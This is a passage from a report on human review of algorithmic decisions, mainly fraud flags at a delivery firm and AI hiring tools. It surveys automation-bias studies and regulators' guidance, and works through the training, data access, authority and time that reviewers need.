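| Overrides 20 flags at random | 4 | 16 | 68 | 0 |
| Overrides half of the false flags and a tenth of the correct ones | 10 | 8 | 82 | 1.28 |
| Has about the same sensitivity but a lower cut-off | 16 | 26 | 70 | 1.30 |

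The share of correct decisions is a poor way to compare these reviewers. Someone who approves every flag gets 80 right, only two fewer than the reviewer who clears ten innocent couriers. d′ can't be calculated for someone who approves everything, because z has no finite value at zero, and a reviewer who never overrides has not shown any ability to tell the cases apart.

Counting overrides is no better. The reviewer with the lower cut-off overrides 42 flags instead of 18 and might seem more independent to a court, but is practically no better at recognising an innocent courier. A firm might still prefer this reviewer, who clears six more innocent couriers and 18 more cheats than the other. That is worthwhile if suspending an innocent courier is more than three times as bad as reinstating a guilty one, which is a judgement about fairness and cost that d′ does not measure.

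In the invented figures for the earlier union veto example, the manager alone had a d′ of 0.97, and the manager and representative together had 1.60. The representative in that example therefore contributed knowledge as well as leniency.

An employer needs many cases with known answers to measure how well a reviewer catches wrong decisions. If a reviewer catches five of ten known false flags, their long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Ten cases would be enough to identify a reviewer who catches none, but not to determine which of two fairly good reviewers is better.

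Testing whether reviewers catch wrong decisions also requires a clear definition of a wrong decision. A fraud flag is wrong if the courier did not cheat, but a wrong hiring decision is harder to define. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could be below the minimum the vendor has set for fairness. But the employer's reviewer may disagree that the result is unfair, and it is unclear whether the vendor's definition binds the employer. With lists this short, inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a reviewer could reasonably want to see more lists before deciding.

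### Following biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring software. The 528 American participants came from an online research panel, not from HR departments. Each had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two résumés had the names of white men and two had the names of Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had rated the work histories on these four as about equally good. The fifth résumé was plainly unsuitable because it described experience in a different occupation.

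Participants first chose without any advice, then with recommendations the researchers had made up, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For well-paid, high-status jobs, participants chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time without advice, 90% of the time when the software recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the software was moderately biased, favouring white candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time.

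The software's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. These participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-white candidates. A reviewer who sincerely claims to ignore the score may therefore be mistaken.

The four main candidates were about equally good, so no single choice was clearly wrong, and the experiment can't provide a hit rate. The bias became visible only when the researchers added up many choices. A recruiter signing off on one shortlist has little chance of noticing such a pattern, which is a strong reason to have system oversight as well.

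The participants may also have been less careful than people whose job is to choose staff. In 15% of the trials they picked the plainly unsuitable candidate, and the researchers discarded those trials. The researchers also discarded 429 more trials because of a mistake in how often the software recommended candidates from each group.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from HR and half from banking, and warned them about the bias. The researchers work mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, which published a longer account in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

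The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. These people became the applicants for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained software to predict how well each would do. A "generic" version, which used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, strongly favoured men. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

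Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, using the generic software, the fair software or no software. The researchers paid HR participants according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved. They warned everyone using the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed this too, and the published example has plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female".

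The warning did not make people more selective, and they were as likely to follow the discriminatory software as the fair software. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The software's recommendations still changed who got chosen. Professionals without software slightly favoured women. Those using the fair software showed no gender preference, while those using the generic version discriminated against women and Italians. A reviewer can therefore reject a large share of the software's recommendations and still pass on its bias. The fair version reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because Germans still tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

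EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this where reviewers have no reason to resist discriminatory software. Participants earned more if their applicant did well, nobody penalised them for discriminating, and the generic software was more accurate than the fair version in the researchers' checks (91% against about 85% for hiring). The experiment is weaker evidence on whether reviewers can detect bias, because the researchers had told them which software discriminated.

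Interviews with 13 participants suggest that the same thing could happen at work. The participants saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. This is the conflict of loyalty described earlier for HR staff, and better detection would not resolve it.

### Recruiters who could look further

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did rather better. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look at the list or skip it, then search the database and contact suitable people.

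Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be selected. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top candidates, 0.81 for the people contacted by recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 for those contacted by recruiters who looked at it before searching.

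Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 could come from differences between the vacancies. A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters looked at the list, the software's top candidates scored 0.71, but the candidates recruiters contacted from the list scored 0.79. The portal hides names, photos and gender in its search results, which makes it less likely that recruiters were balancing the list by name.

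The score also rose with the attention a candidate received. When recruiters used the list, the score was 0.73 for candidates they saw, 0.78 for those whose CV they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. It was highest, at 0.88, for people they found in their own searches after checking the list.

These recruiters could open a full CV and look for someone better, while participants in the two experiments could only choose among the candidates they were shown. This may be why the recruiters reduced the software's bias, although the study didn't test this explanation. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers measured only the balance between men and women. They don't know who got the jobs, so a more balanced list could still have contained worse matches. In another study they cite, software balanced the lists by gender before people assessed the candidates. This reduced gender bias in some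 professions but not in others, where the people choosing had strong preferences.

### More accurate software and less attention

Reviewers might also become careless because the software is usually right. Dell'Acqua explains why with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In it, a reviewer benefits from a correct decision, but checking a case takes effort, so the reviewer checks only when they doubt the software's answer enough.

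Suppose a reviewer at the delivery firm minds the effort of checking a flag as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If 20 of every 100 flags are false and the reviewer can't tell which, it is worth checking all of them. In the model a check always finds the truth, so no innocent courier is suspended. The vendor then improves the software until only eight in 100 flags are false. Checking is no longer worth the effort, so the reviewer approves every flag, and eight innocent couriers are suspended for every 100 flagged. The better software leads to worse decisions whenever the share of false flags falls below 10% but stays above zero.

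Dell'Acqua tested this by asking 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and pick the applicants whose mathematical ability was above a set level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a known answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without software, and others used software that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions gave its approximate accuracy.

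| Software's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Recruiters' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the 75% software put in more effort, spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% software. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups clicked to see more information almost equally often.

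The evidence that better software led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p-value of about 0.5). Dell'Acqua's main finding depends on another score, which also gave recruiters credit for being confident when they were right. On that score the p-value was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controlled for.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this part of the result would replicate. The instructions for the two systems differed in tone as well as in the percentages. They described the 85% software as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% software as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording may have made people pay attention. Recruiters with the better software were right slightly more often than those with none, but Ethan Mollick, in a passage Collins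 quotes from the book *Co-Intelligence*, writes that they did worse.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% software would have done much better by accepting every recommendation, which is a larger problem for human review. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call oversight "synergy" when a person and software together outperform either alone. The recruiters with the 85% software did not achieve this, and those with the 75% software performed almost exactly as well as the software alone.

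Dell'Acqua's averages allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters overrode wrong and right recommendations. Of every 100 recommendations from the 85% software, 15 were wrong. Recruiters followed 74 and were right about 74% of the time, so they must have overridden about eight of the wrong recommendations and 18 of the 85 right ones. That gives a hit rate of about 52%, a false-alarm rate of about 22% and a d′ of about 0.8. They lost more correct decisions by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching mistakes. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% software would have caught about 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided. Dell'Acqua adjusted the averages for recruiters' characteristics, which may have distorted either estimate.

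Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable where the reviewer sees the same information as the software and cannot get more. The recruiters could not give an applicant a mathematics test, but a reviewer at the delivery firm can phone the porter. If reviewers never made enquiries like this, Collins's argument would apply to them too.

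### What might improve detection

Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status, and companies use similar tests in unconscious bias training. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among participants who took the test first.

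The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but no comparison between individual groups was significant. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13% for high-status jobs, while preference for Asian candidates fell by a similar amount for low-status jobs. The researchers describe both changes as moves against common stereotypes, but an Asian applicant for a low-status job would not have benefited. These results support studying this kind of training further more than they support relying on it.

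What a course covers also matters. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that training overseers and showing them how confident the software is have both had inconsistent effects. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, neither experience of hiring nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped predict people's choices. Dell'Acqua reports that more experienced recruiters accounted for much of the benefit of the 75% software, but the difference between them and less experienced recruiters is smaller than its margin of error, so it could be due to chance.

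Reviewers could judge a case before they see the score, so that the score does not influence how they read the evidence. None of these studies tests this properly. Gaudeul and colleagues asked every participant to write down what they valued in an applicant before giving them any advice, and the discriminatory software still changed their choices. No group skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it helped. The Danish recruiters instead looked at the software's list before they searched, and the people they then found were the most balanced group. That is a reason to test the idea before making it a rule, and the delivery firm could easily do so by hiding the score of 74 until the reviewer has written a short assessment.

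Explanations have a mixed record. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people less likely to follow bad advice, but the effect depended on the kind of explanation and seemed stronger on difficult tasks. Gaudeul and colleagues gave everyone who had software an explanation showing that gender had influenced the grade, and people still followed the advice. The data scientists who missed planted errors had tools to explain the model but didn't recognise what the explanation showed. A reviewer therefore has to notice the fault and have a reason to act on it.

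Holding reviewers accountable could supply that reason, depending on what they are accountable for. Dell'Acqua paid every recruiter for accuracy, but those with the 85% software were still less accurate than the software itself. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might work. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants earned money for following the discriminatory software. At the delivery firm, a bonus for clearing the queue quickly would encourage reviewers to approve suspensions, as would a penalty for every reinstated courier who steals again. Rewarding reviewers for correct decisions would be better, but the firm would have to keep investigating suspensions after they took effect to learn which ones were wrong.

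A second reviewer can also help. Uber requires both reviewers to agree before it suspends someone. If they work separately and each recognises half of the innocent couriers, they would clear 15 of the 20 under this rule. If each also overrides a tenth of the correct flags, they would clear about 15 of the 80 cheats as well, and d′ would rise from 1.28 to about 1.55. If both instead had to agree to clear someone, they would clear only five innocent couriers and about one cheat, and d′ would be about 1.65. Sensitivity improves under either rule, but the choice of rule largely determines whether the remaining mistakes are innocent couriers suspended or cheats cleared.

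The gain disappears if both reviewers make the same mistakes, so letting one see the other's decision may be risky. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. Jobindex's records might have shown how pairs of recruiters perform, but Kaya and Bogers left out the 11% of vacancies that several people handled because they wanted to study individual recruiters.

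Practice on cases with known answers is promising but largely untested in these studies. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters feedback on 12 practice applications, eight of them with the software's advice. Software that was 85% accurate would make about one mistake in those eight on average, and roughly one recruiter in four would see none. This could teach recruiters that the software is reliable without showing them what its mistakes look like. The delivery firm could instead choose 30 closed cases that include ten false flags with different causes, such as poor reception, a shared flat or a second-hand phone. It would need to tell reviewers that errors are more common in the exercise than in real work, or they might override too many flags.

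The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews similarly complained that they never learned whether their own decisions or the software's had been right, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

### From hiring to dismissal

All of these studies concern hiring or lending, and there are reasons to expect reviewers of dismissals to do better. They can investigate what happened instead of predicting how someone will perform, and the worker can respond. A reviewer who has an hour and can make phone calls also has a much better chance of finding a mistake than Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who spent 20 or 30 seconds on each application, or Wilson and colleagues' participants, who had less than a minute for each résumé.

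But reviewers of dismissals also face pressures that the experiments left out. Participants in Dell'Acqua's study had no superior counting their overrides, and they would not have to explain why a reinstated courier had stolen again. A flag is also an accusation, and some reviewers may read the rest of the file as support for it, whereas a recruiter who sees a low score may just move on to the next candidate.

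The experiments were also short. Dell'Acqua's recruiters became faster in the second half of the main task without becoming less accurate, but the task lasted only about an hour. The delivery firm's reviewer handles 1,200 flags a year and may be less attentive by the thousandth. The Danish data cover 27 months and show no such decline. Among recruiters who used the list, the balance between men and women improved over time, although the software's recommendations for those vacancies also became more balanced.

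None of these studies compares HR staff with union representatives, engineers or outsiders. The Joint Research Centre's experiment included two professions, but the HR staff chose job applicants and the bankers chose borrowers, so a difference between them could have come from the task. Gaube and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers from fields including psychology, computer science and law, list who is qualified to oversee AI as an open question. They suggest dividing the work, with an operator checking single outputs, an expert in the field reviewing borderline cases and developers watching how the system behaves over time. This resembles splitting review between an HR officer, a union representative and an engineer, but they didn't test their proposal against a single well-prepared reviewer.

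A direct comparison would not be hard to design. Researchers could give the same 100 closed cases, including 20 known false flags, to groups of HR officers, union representatives, engineers and arbitrators, and calculate each group's hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′. They would need two rounds. In the first, everyone would see the same file, which would show whether any profession is better at judging the evidence. In the second, each group could also make the enquiries open to it at work, because the main advantage of union representatives may be that couriers are willing to talk to them, and that of engineers may be easy access to the raw position data.

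## The training, access, time and authority the role needs

No experiment has shown which profession reviews best, so an employer has to start with what the reviewer must be able to do. Regulators and researchers have each described parts of the role, but employers will have to define the rest.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and six co-authors from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions:

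- causal power, the ability to change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and what would reduce it
- self-control, the ability to make a decision and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly

A reviewer at the delivery firm could fail on any of these. An HR officer has no causal power if a director routinely reverses their decisions, and too little epistemic access if all they see is "location mismatch: 3". Someone reading the ninetieth file of the day may have the power and the information but be too tired to concentrate, which counts as a lack of self-control. A district manager who mainly wants fewer complaints has the wrong intentions.

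Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, a firm cannot make a manager responsible for a suspension just by putting the manager's name on it. *Don't blame me* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one. Suspending a courier is very different from overseeing a drone, but a reviewer who cannot stop suspensions may feel similarly detached.

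Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a person meet the four conditions, not as a condition itself, so sending a reviewer on a course is not enough. They admit that their definitions are vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", and that researchers still have to test how much each measure helps.

The right intentions are the hardest condition to write into a job description, and Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that directly corresponds to them. They give the example of an HR manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. This seems to imply that a reviewer should have no bonus or target that depends on the decision, including targets for complaints, staffing or clearing the queue. *Design Considerations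 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could also encourage the right intentions, though it would not keep out people with conflicting interests.

### What two regulators advise

In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes parts of the guidance as mandatory, but the authority's own announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents it as practical help.

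Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists the four parts of the guidance as people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority's earlier consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), uses the same structure and explains each part with questions and examples.

The part on people covers what reviewers know and whether they can consider facts the software misses. In one example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer sees that the worker had a dental appointment. In the part on technology and design, the authority warns that a red risk score can make someone look guilty before the reviewer has read anything else.

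Process includes timing, workload and the reviewer's authority. The draft describes a manager who can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to change the system. Governance covers written policy, training and testing. The authority insists that the organisation keeps ultimate responsibility.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, begins by describing assumptions that make oversight look more reliable than it is. One is that people with formal authority can use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

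Another assumption is that reviewers will try to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for welfare repayments, but their targets prioritised the number of notices over accuracy.

EDPS adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues but describes the third as being able to override the system, which largely repeats the first. The original third condition is more useful to an employer because it covers tiredness and boredom. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) does address these, with workload limits, job rotation and breaks. EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, so private employers can borrow from it but don't have to follow it.

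### What the reviewer must know

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to broadly understand how an algorithm reaches its results, and asks whether they know basic statistics. It accepts that one person may not be able to master both the decision and the technology. In that case, it suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

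Neither regulator specifies which knowledge a reviewer may leave to others. A sensible rule is that the reviewer must know enough to notice when something needs checking, and a specialist can then check it. At the delivery firm, this rule would divide the knowledge between reviewer and specialist as follows.

| Subject | Every reviewer must know | A specialist can supply |
|---|---|---|
| What the system measures | The main inputs, what they leave out, and how many flags in 100 are false | Error rates by district or type of phone |
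| The score | That 74 does not mean a 74% chance of fraud, and that it is close to the threshold | The score without the position data |
| Employment and equality law | When a worker is entitled to a hearing, and what discrimination can look like | Advice on a disputed contract or a disability |
| The job | How deliveries work, including what couriers do when nobody answers the door | Details of a particular building |
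| The worker's account | How to explain the accusation, ask open questions and follow up the answers | Interpreting, or support for the worker |

The EDPS also wants systems to display a confidence score. The reviewer must know that this score is only the software's own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. If the score is 90% on each of 50 flags, about 45 of the flags should be correct. An engineer can check this against closed cases, and if only 30 were correct, reviewers should disregard the score.

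The Dutch authority expects reviewers to have the knowledge that the decision requires. Deciding on a suspension requires some knowledge of employment law, although the regulators don't list it. For example, the software might treat long stops as suspicious when a courier has a walking difficulty and takes longer to reach each door. The reviewer must recognise that the case needs a lawyer, but needn't know how a tribunal would rule.

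The Dutch authority also asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, which is a good test of whether they know the job. In its delivery service example, the algorithm uses the customer's rating, while a person judges whether the complaint is specific and serious enough. A vague complaint may come from a customer who wants to harass the courier. The three complaints in the courier's case were specific, but a reviewer who knows the work would ask whether the customers had checked with the porter.

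### The AI literacy duty and real courses

From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required firms to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, firms have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lawmakers explain that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller firms in particular.

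This duty is too weak to guarantee a competent reviewer. The delivery firm could probably satisfy it with a general course that doesn't cover false flags. The separate duty to ensure overseers are competent and trained will not bind employers until December 2027.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's AI regulator, suggests a fuller programme in *AI literacy*. Staff would first learn the basics of data and AI, then study the technology their organisation uses and its risks, and finally train for their own role. The regulator does not require a certificate but recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm.

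Free courses can cover the first stage. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform AI Campus, recommends two of the platform's courses, "Einführung in die KI" (introduction to AI) and "EU AI Act Essentials". The University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI* has six chapters, including ones on machine learning, neural networks and the effects of AI on society. The university has awarded two European study credits for it, which represent 50 to 60 hours of work. Its lessons on probability would be especially useful to a reviewer, because they teach how to calculate the chance that a positive result is wrong. However, no general course can teach a reviewer how the delivery firm's software handles a lost GPS signal.

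The EDPS recommends training reviewers on the actual system, with examples of its failures and practice in responding to them. Reviewers should also learn which mistake is worse, for example suspending an innocent courier or clearing a guilty one. Trainers could test reviewers with questions from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens about how the output changes if one input changes and which groups the algorithm might flag more often.

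The authority also wants trainers to tell reviewers explicitly that they can reject a result without facing negative consequences. But one Polish adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct the algorithm's results because "the Ministry will check it".

Neither regulator says how long the training should take. The delivery firm might allow 16 hours, split equally between the software, law and procedure, interviewing, and a shift accompanying a courier. Reviewing 30 closed cases with known answers, at 45 minutes each, would add 22.5 hours, bringing the total to 38.5, about a working week. These practice cases take up more than half the time because training has had mixed results in experiments, and a reviewer who has never found a false flag in training may not find one at work.

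### What the reviewer must be able to see

The reviewer needs the data behind the score, and the Dutch authority asks whether reviewers can also correct or add to that data. Sterz and colleagues point out that the AI Act's list of what overseers must understand includes the system's output but not its input. The input matters more in the courier's case because the score does not show how imprecise the phone's position was.

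Logs should record what the software did with these data and which threshold applied that day. If the firm lowered the threshold from 80 to 70 in March, a courier flagged in April for scoring 74 would not have been flagged for the same score in February. The reviewer also needs comparable cases. Neither regulator lists old thresholds or comparable cases, but without them a reviewer could not tell whether the courier or the system had changed.

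Reviewers can be given too much data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that an algorithm may use thousands of data points, too many for a person to grasp. The EDPS would hide sensitive data that the review doesn't need. The delivery firm could put the complaints, the positions and their margins on the first page and link to the full logs. It could hide other couriers' names, since reviewers can compare cases without them.

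The vendor's documents should explain what the score means, where the training data came from and when the software tends to fail. An employer may have trouble getting these documents. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises the responses to the Dutch draft from public bodies, companies, trade associations and academics. According to PPC Land (2025), organisations asked whether they could impose requirements on outside developers. Some respondents thought meaningful review was impossible if nobody could understand the algorithm's data and processes.

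The delivery firm could require the vendor to answer a reviewer's question within two working days, since platforms have only two weeks to answer a request for review. It would also need a rule for questions the vendor fails to answer, and the fairest is probably to disregard any evidence against the worker that nobody can check. Some workers who cheated would go unpunished, but the firm would have a reason to choose a more open vendor.

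Finally, the reviewer must be able to reach the worker. The Dutch authority notes that people can find requests for more information burdensome, and wants reviewers to learn when to contact them. When a worker could lose their income over an accusation of theft, there is little reason not to call them first.

### The power to put things right

The reviewer must be able to delay a suspension until the review is finished, since the courier would otherwise lose pay while waiting. If accounts stay open during a two-day review and each of the 80 cheats steals one €15 meal a day, the firm loses €2,400 a month. Suspending everyone for those two days would cost the 20 innocent couriers €4,000 in earnings, at €100 a day each. The firm could make an exception for allegations of danger to customers, provided a person decides on the suspension.

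The reviewer should be able to correct the data behind a decision as well as reverse the decision itself. The reviewer should also be able to pay compensation for mistakes discovered only on appeal. Allowing payments of up to €500 per case without a director's approval would cover five days' earnings. The Platform Work Directive requires compensation in some cases but leaves the firm to decide who authorises it, so this limit is a practical suggestion to keep small payments from waiting weeks for a signature.

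Whether a reviewer should be able to stop the whole system is less clear. Sterz and colleagues think a factory robot might need a stop button, but that for software assessing university applications it might be enough to disregard the output and report problems to the vendor. The EDPS goes further in its checklist, recommending "stop-the-line" authority to pause or halt the entire system over a suspected systemic fault. The delivery firm's software produces 100 flags a month, so a fault can harm many couriers before the vendor replies to a report.

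The firm should decide in advance what will trigger a pause. If reviewers normally clear 20 of 100 flags a month, chance alone would bring the number to 30 or more only about once in 90 months, so 30 is a reasonable signal that something has changed. But a fault affecting a single tower block would never produce 30 false flags, so three false flags with the same confirmed cause should also trigger a check.

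Stopping the whole system would leave all 80 cheats unflagged each month. In the earlier test, removing only the position data spared 14 of the 20 innocent couriers and missed 21 cheats. The reviewer should therefore be able to switch off one faulty input as well as the whole system. An engineer can then correct the fault before anyone switches the input back on.

These powers will help little if reviewers expect to suffer for using them. The EDPS wants reviewers to be able to stop the system without risk of reprisal. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says firms should not punish a reviewer for a mistake, but also that incorrect decisions may have consequences. These statements are compatible if firms respond to honest mistakes with feedback and more training, and discipline only reviewers who don't read the files or who deliberately favour one side.

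Outside platform work, the employer would have to put this protection in the reviewer's contract. The contract could exclude the number of overrides from appraisals, require written reasons for removing a reviewer, and set a fixed term of, say, two years. Johann Laux, a researcher whose proposals EDPS summarises, recommends term limits or rotation for overseers so that they don't grow too close to the institution. A fixed term would also make it harder to remove someone early for clearing too many couriers, although the firm would regularly lose experienced reviewers.

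### How much time a review takes

Reviewing 100 files a month takes about eight hours at five minutes per file, but at 45 minutes per file it takes 75 hours, roughly half of a full-time job.

In a 45-minute review, five minutes is enough to read the file. The reviewer might spend another ten minutes checking the position data, five looking at earlier cases at the same address, 15 talking to the courier and ten writing down the reasons. If the reviewer also has to find a porter or a customer, the case may take an hour or more.

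If an hour of the reviewer's time costs €40, the slower reviews cost €3,000 a month and the faster ones about €330. Suppose the slower reviews clear 16 of the 20 innocent couriers and the faster ones only four. The slower reviews then cost the firm about €220 extra for each additional innocent courier they clear, little more than two days of that courier's earnings. The comparison depends on how many more mistakes the slower reviews catch, which the firm should measure.

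The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens believes no single length of time suits every decision. It recommends testing a system with reviewers before using it and finding out how long they need. The EDPS would set a maximum workload for each shift, keep reviewers free of other tasks while they review, and require breaks after emotionally demanding decisions.

A monthly average can hide a sudden surge. The delivery firm's reviewer would normally handle five files a day, which takes less than four hours. If a faulty map update flagged 40 couriers in one morning, the reviews would take 30 hours, or five days for one reviewer at the maximum of eight files a day. The couriers' accounts should stay open during that time, and a surge like this is a good reason to pause the system.

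### Dividing the role among three people

One person is unlikely to have all this knowledge, but the delivery firm could divide the role. An HR officer would hear the courier, decide and sign the reasons. An engineer would report on the data and could delay a decision if the data were unreliable, but would not judge whether the courier was guilty. A worker representative could require a new review by a second HR officer or an outsider, and a check of the system if several cases seemed to share a cause.

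No regulator prescribes this arrangement. It combines the Dutch authority's team-in-the-loop with what each candidate reviewer does well, and no representative has to approve a member's suspension.

The representative would need data to use this power well. Adams-Prassl would give representatives access to individual workers' data in a machine-readable format, if those workers consent. He would also give employers a month to answer representatives' requests for further information about a system. That is fast enough for examining a threshold but too slow for a courier about to lose an account. ETUC also wants representatives to have access to relevant data and a right to training.

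In the case of the courier with a score of 74, the engineer would report first, explaining that the phone's margin of error was 200 metres on all three occasions, that the score falls to 55 without the position data, and that two other couriers had mismatches at the same address. The engineer would add that the data cannot show whether the customers received their food.

The HR officer then calls the courier, who talks to the representative before admitting to leaving the food with a porter. The porter remembers two of the three bags. The evidence on the third is still incomplete, but the position data no longer support the accusation, and one missing meal would not normally have triggered a flag. The HR officer keeps the account open and reminds the courier of the rule on handing over food.

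The engineer corrects the record, and the representative asks for a check of the other mismatches at that address, which may lead the firm to change how it counts them.

The division would be most useful if the HR officer got the case wrong. If the officer suspended the courier because the porter couldn't remember the third bag, for example, the representative could send the case to someone who had not taken part in the first decision. For decisions with serious effects, EDPS would have more than one person review every case independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. Two reviewers per case would double the 75 hours to 150. Offering a second review only on request would take less time, but couriers who never ask would not get one.

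Suppose the engineer spends ten minutes on each flag and the HR officer 35, which again makes 75 hours a month. If the representative triggers nine further reviews, each taking three people an hour, the total rises to 102 hours. At €40 an hour, this costs the firm €4,080 a month.

### Shared responsibility and small firms

When three people share a review, each may assume that another has checked the important point. The engineer might leave the question of the tower block to the HR officer, who expects any problem with the address to appear in the data report. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sees an advantage in teams because no single reviewer carries all the responsibility, but the result may be that nobody takes responsibility for an innocent courier's case.

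Respondents to the Dutch consultation had the opposite worry, according to PPC Land. They warned that firms would shift accountability to individual reviewers, even where the organisation's wider choices had caused the error. The delivery firm could deal with both risks by making the HR officer answerable for the decision, the engineer for the data report, and a named director for the system and its threshold. After a serious mistake, EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. For example, if the HR officer had 30 files to review that day, the director who allowed that workload should have to explain why.

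The engineer's wording could also decide the case in practice. "The position data are unreliable" and "the position data do not rule out fraud" might describe the same record, but they would suggest different decisions to an HR officer in a hurry. A standard report that begins with the margin of error and the recalculated score would make the decision depend less on the engineer's wording.

A small firm may have neither an engineer nor an HR department, so the owner may have to review the flags. With 15 couriers and the same rate of flags, the firm would have about 18 flags a year, three or four of them false. Reviewing them for 45 minutes each would take less than 14 hours a year, so the owner would have enough time. But the owner would see too few false flags to learn to recognise them, and nobody could measure how well the owner was reviewing them.

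Twenty such firms could share a trained reviewer through a trade association. Together they would have 300 couriers and 30 flags a month, which would take 22.5 hours to review. The reviewer would also be more independent than the owner of any one firm, but the owners would have to agree in advance to accept the decisions. A firm that can't arrange this could use the software to find cases worth a conversation and never suspend anyone because of the score. The owner would still have to investigate the complaint itself.

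### Testing reviewers with planted errors

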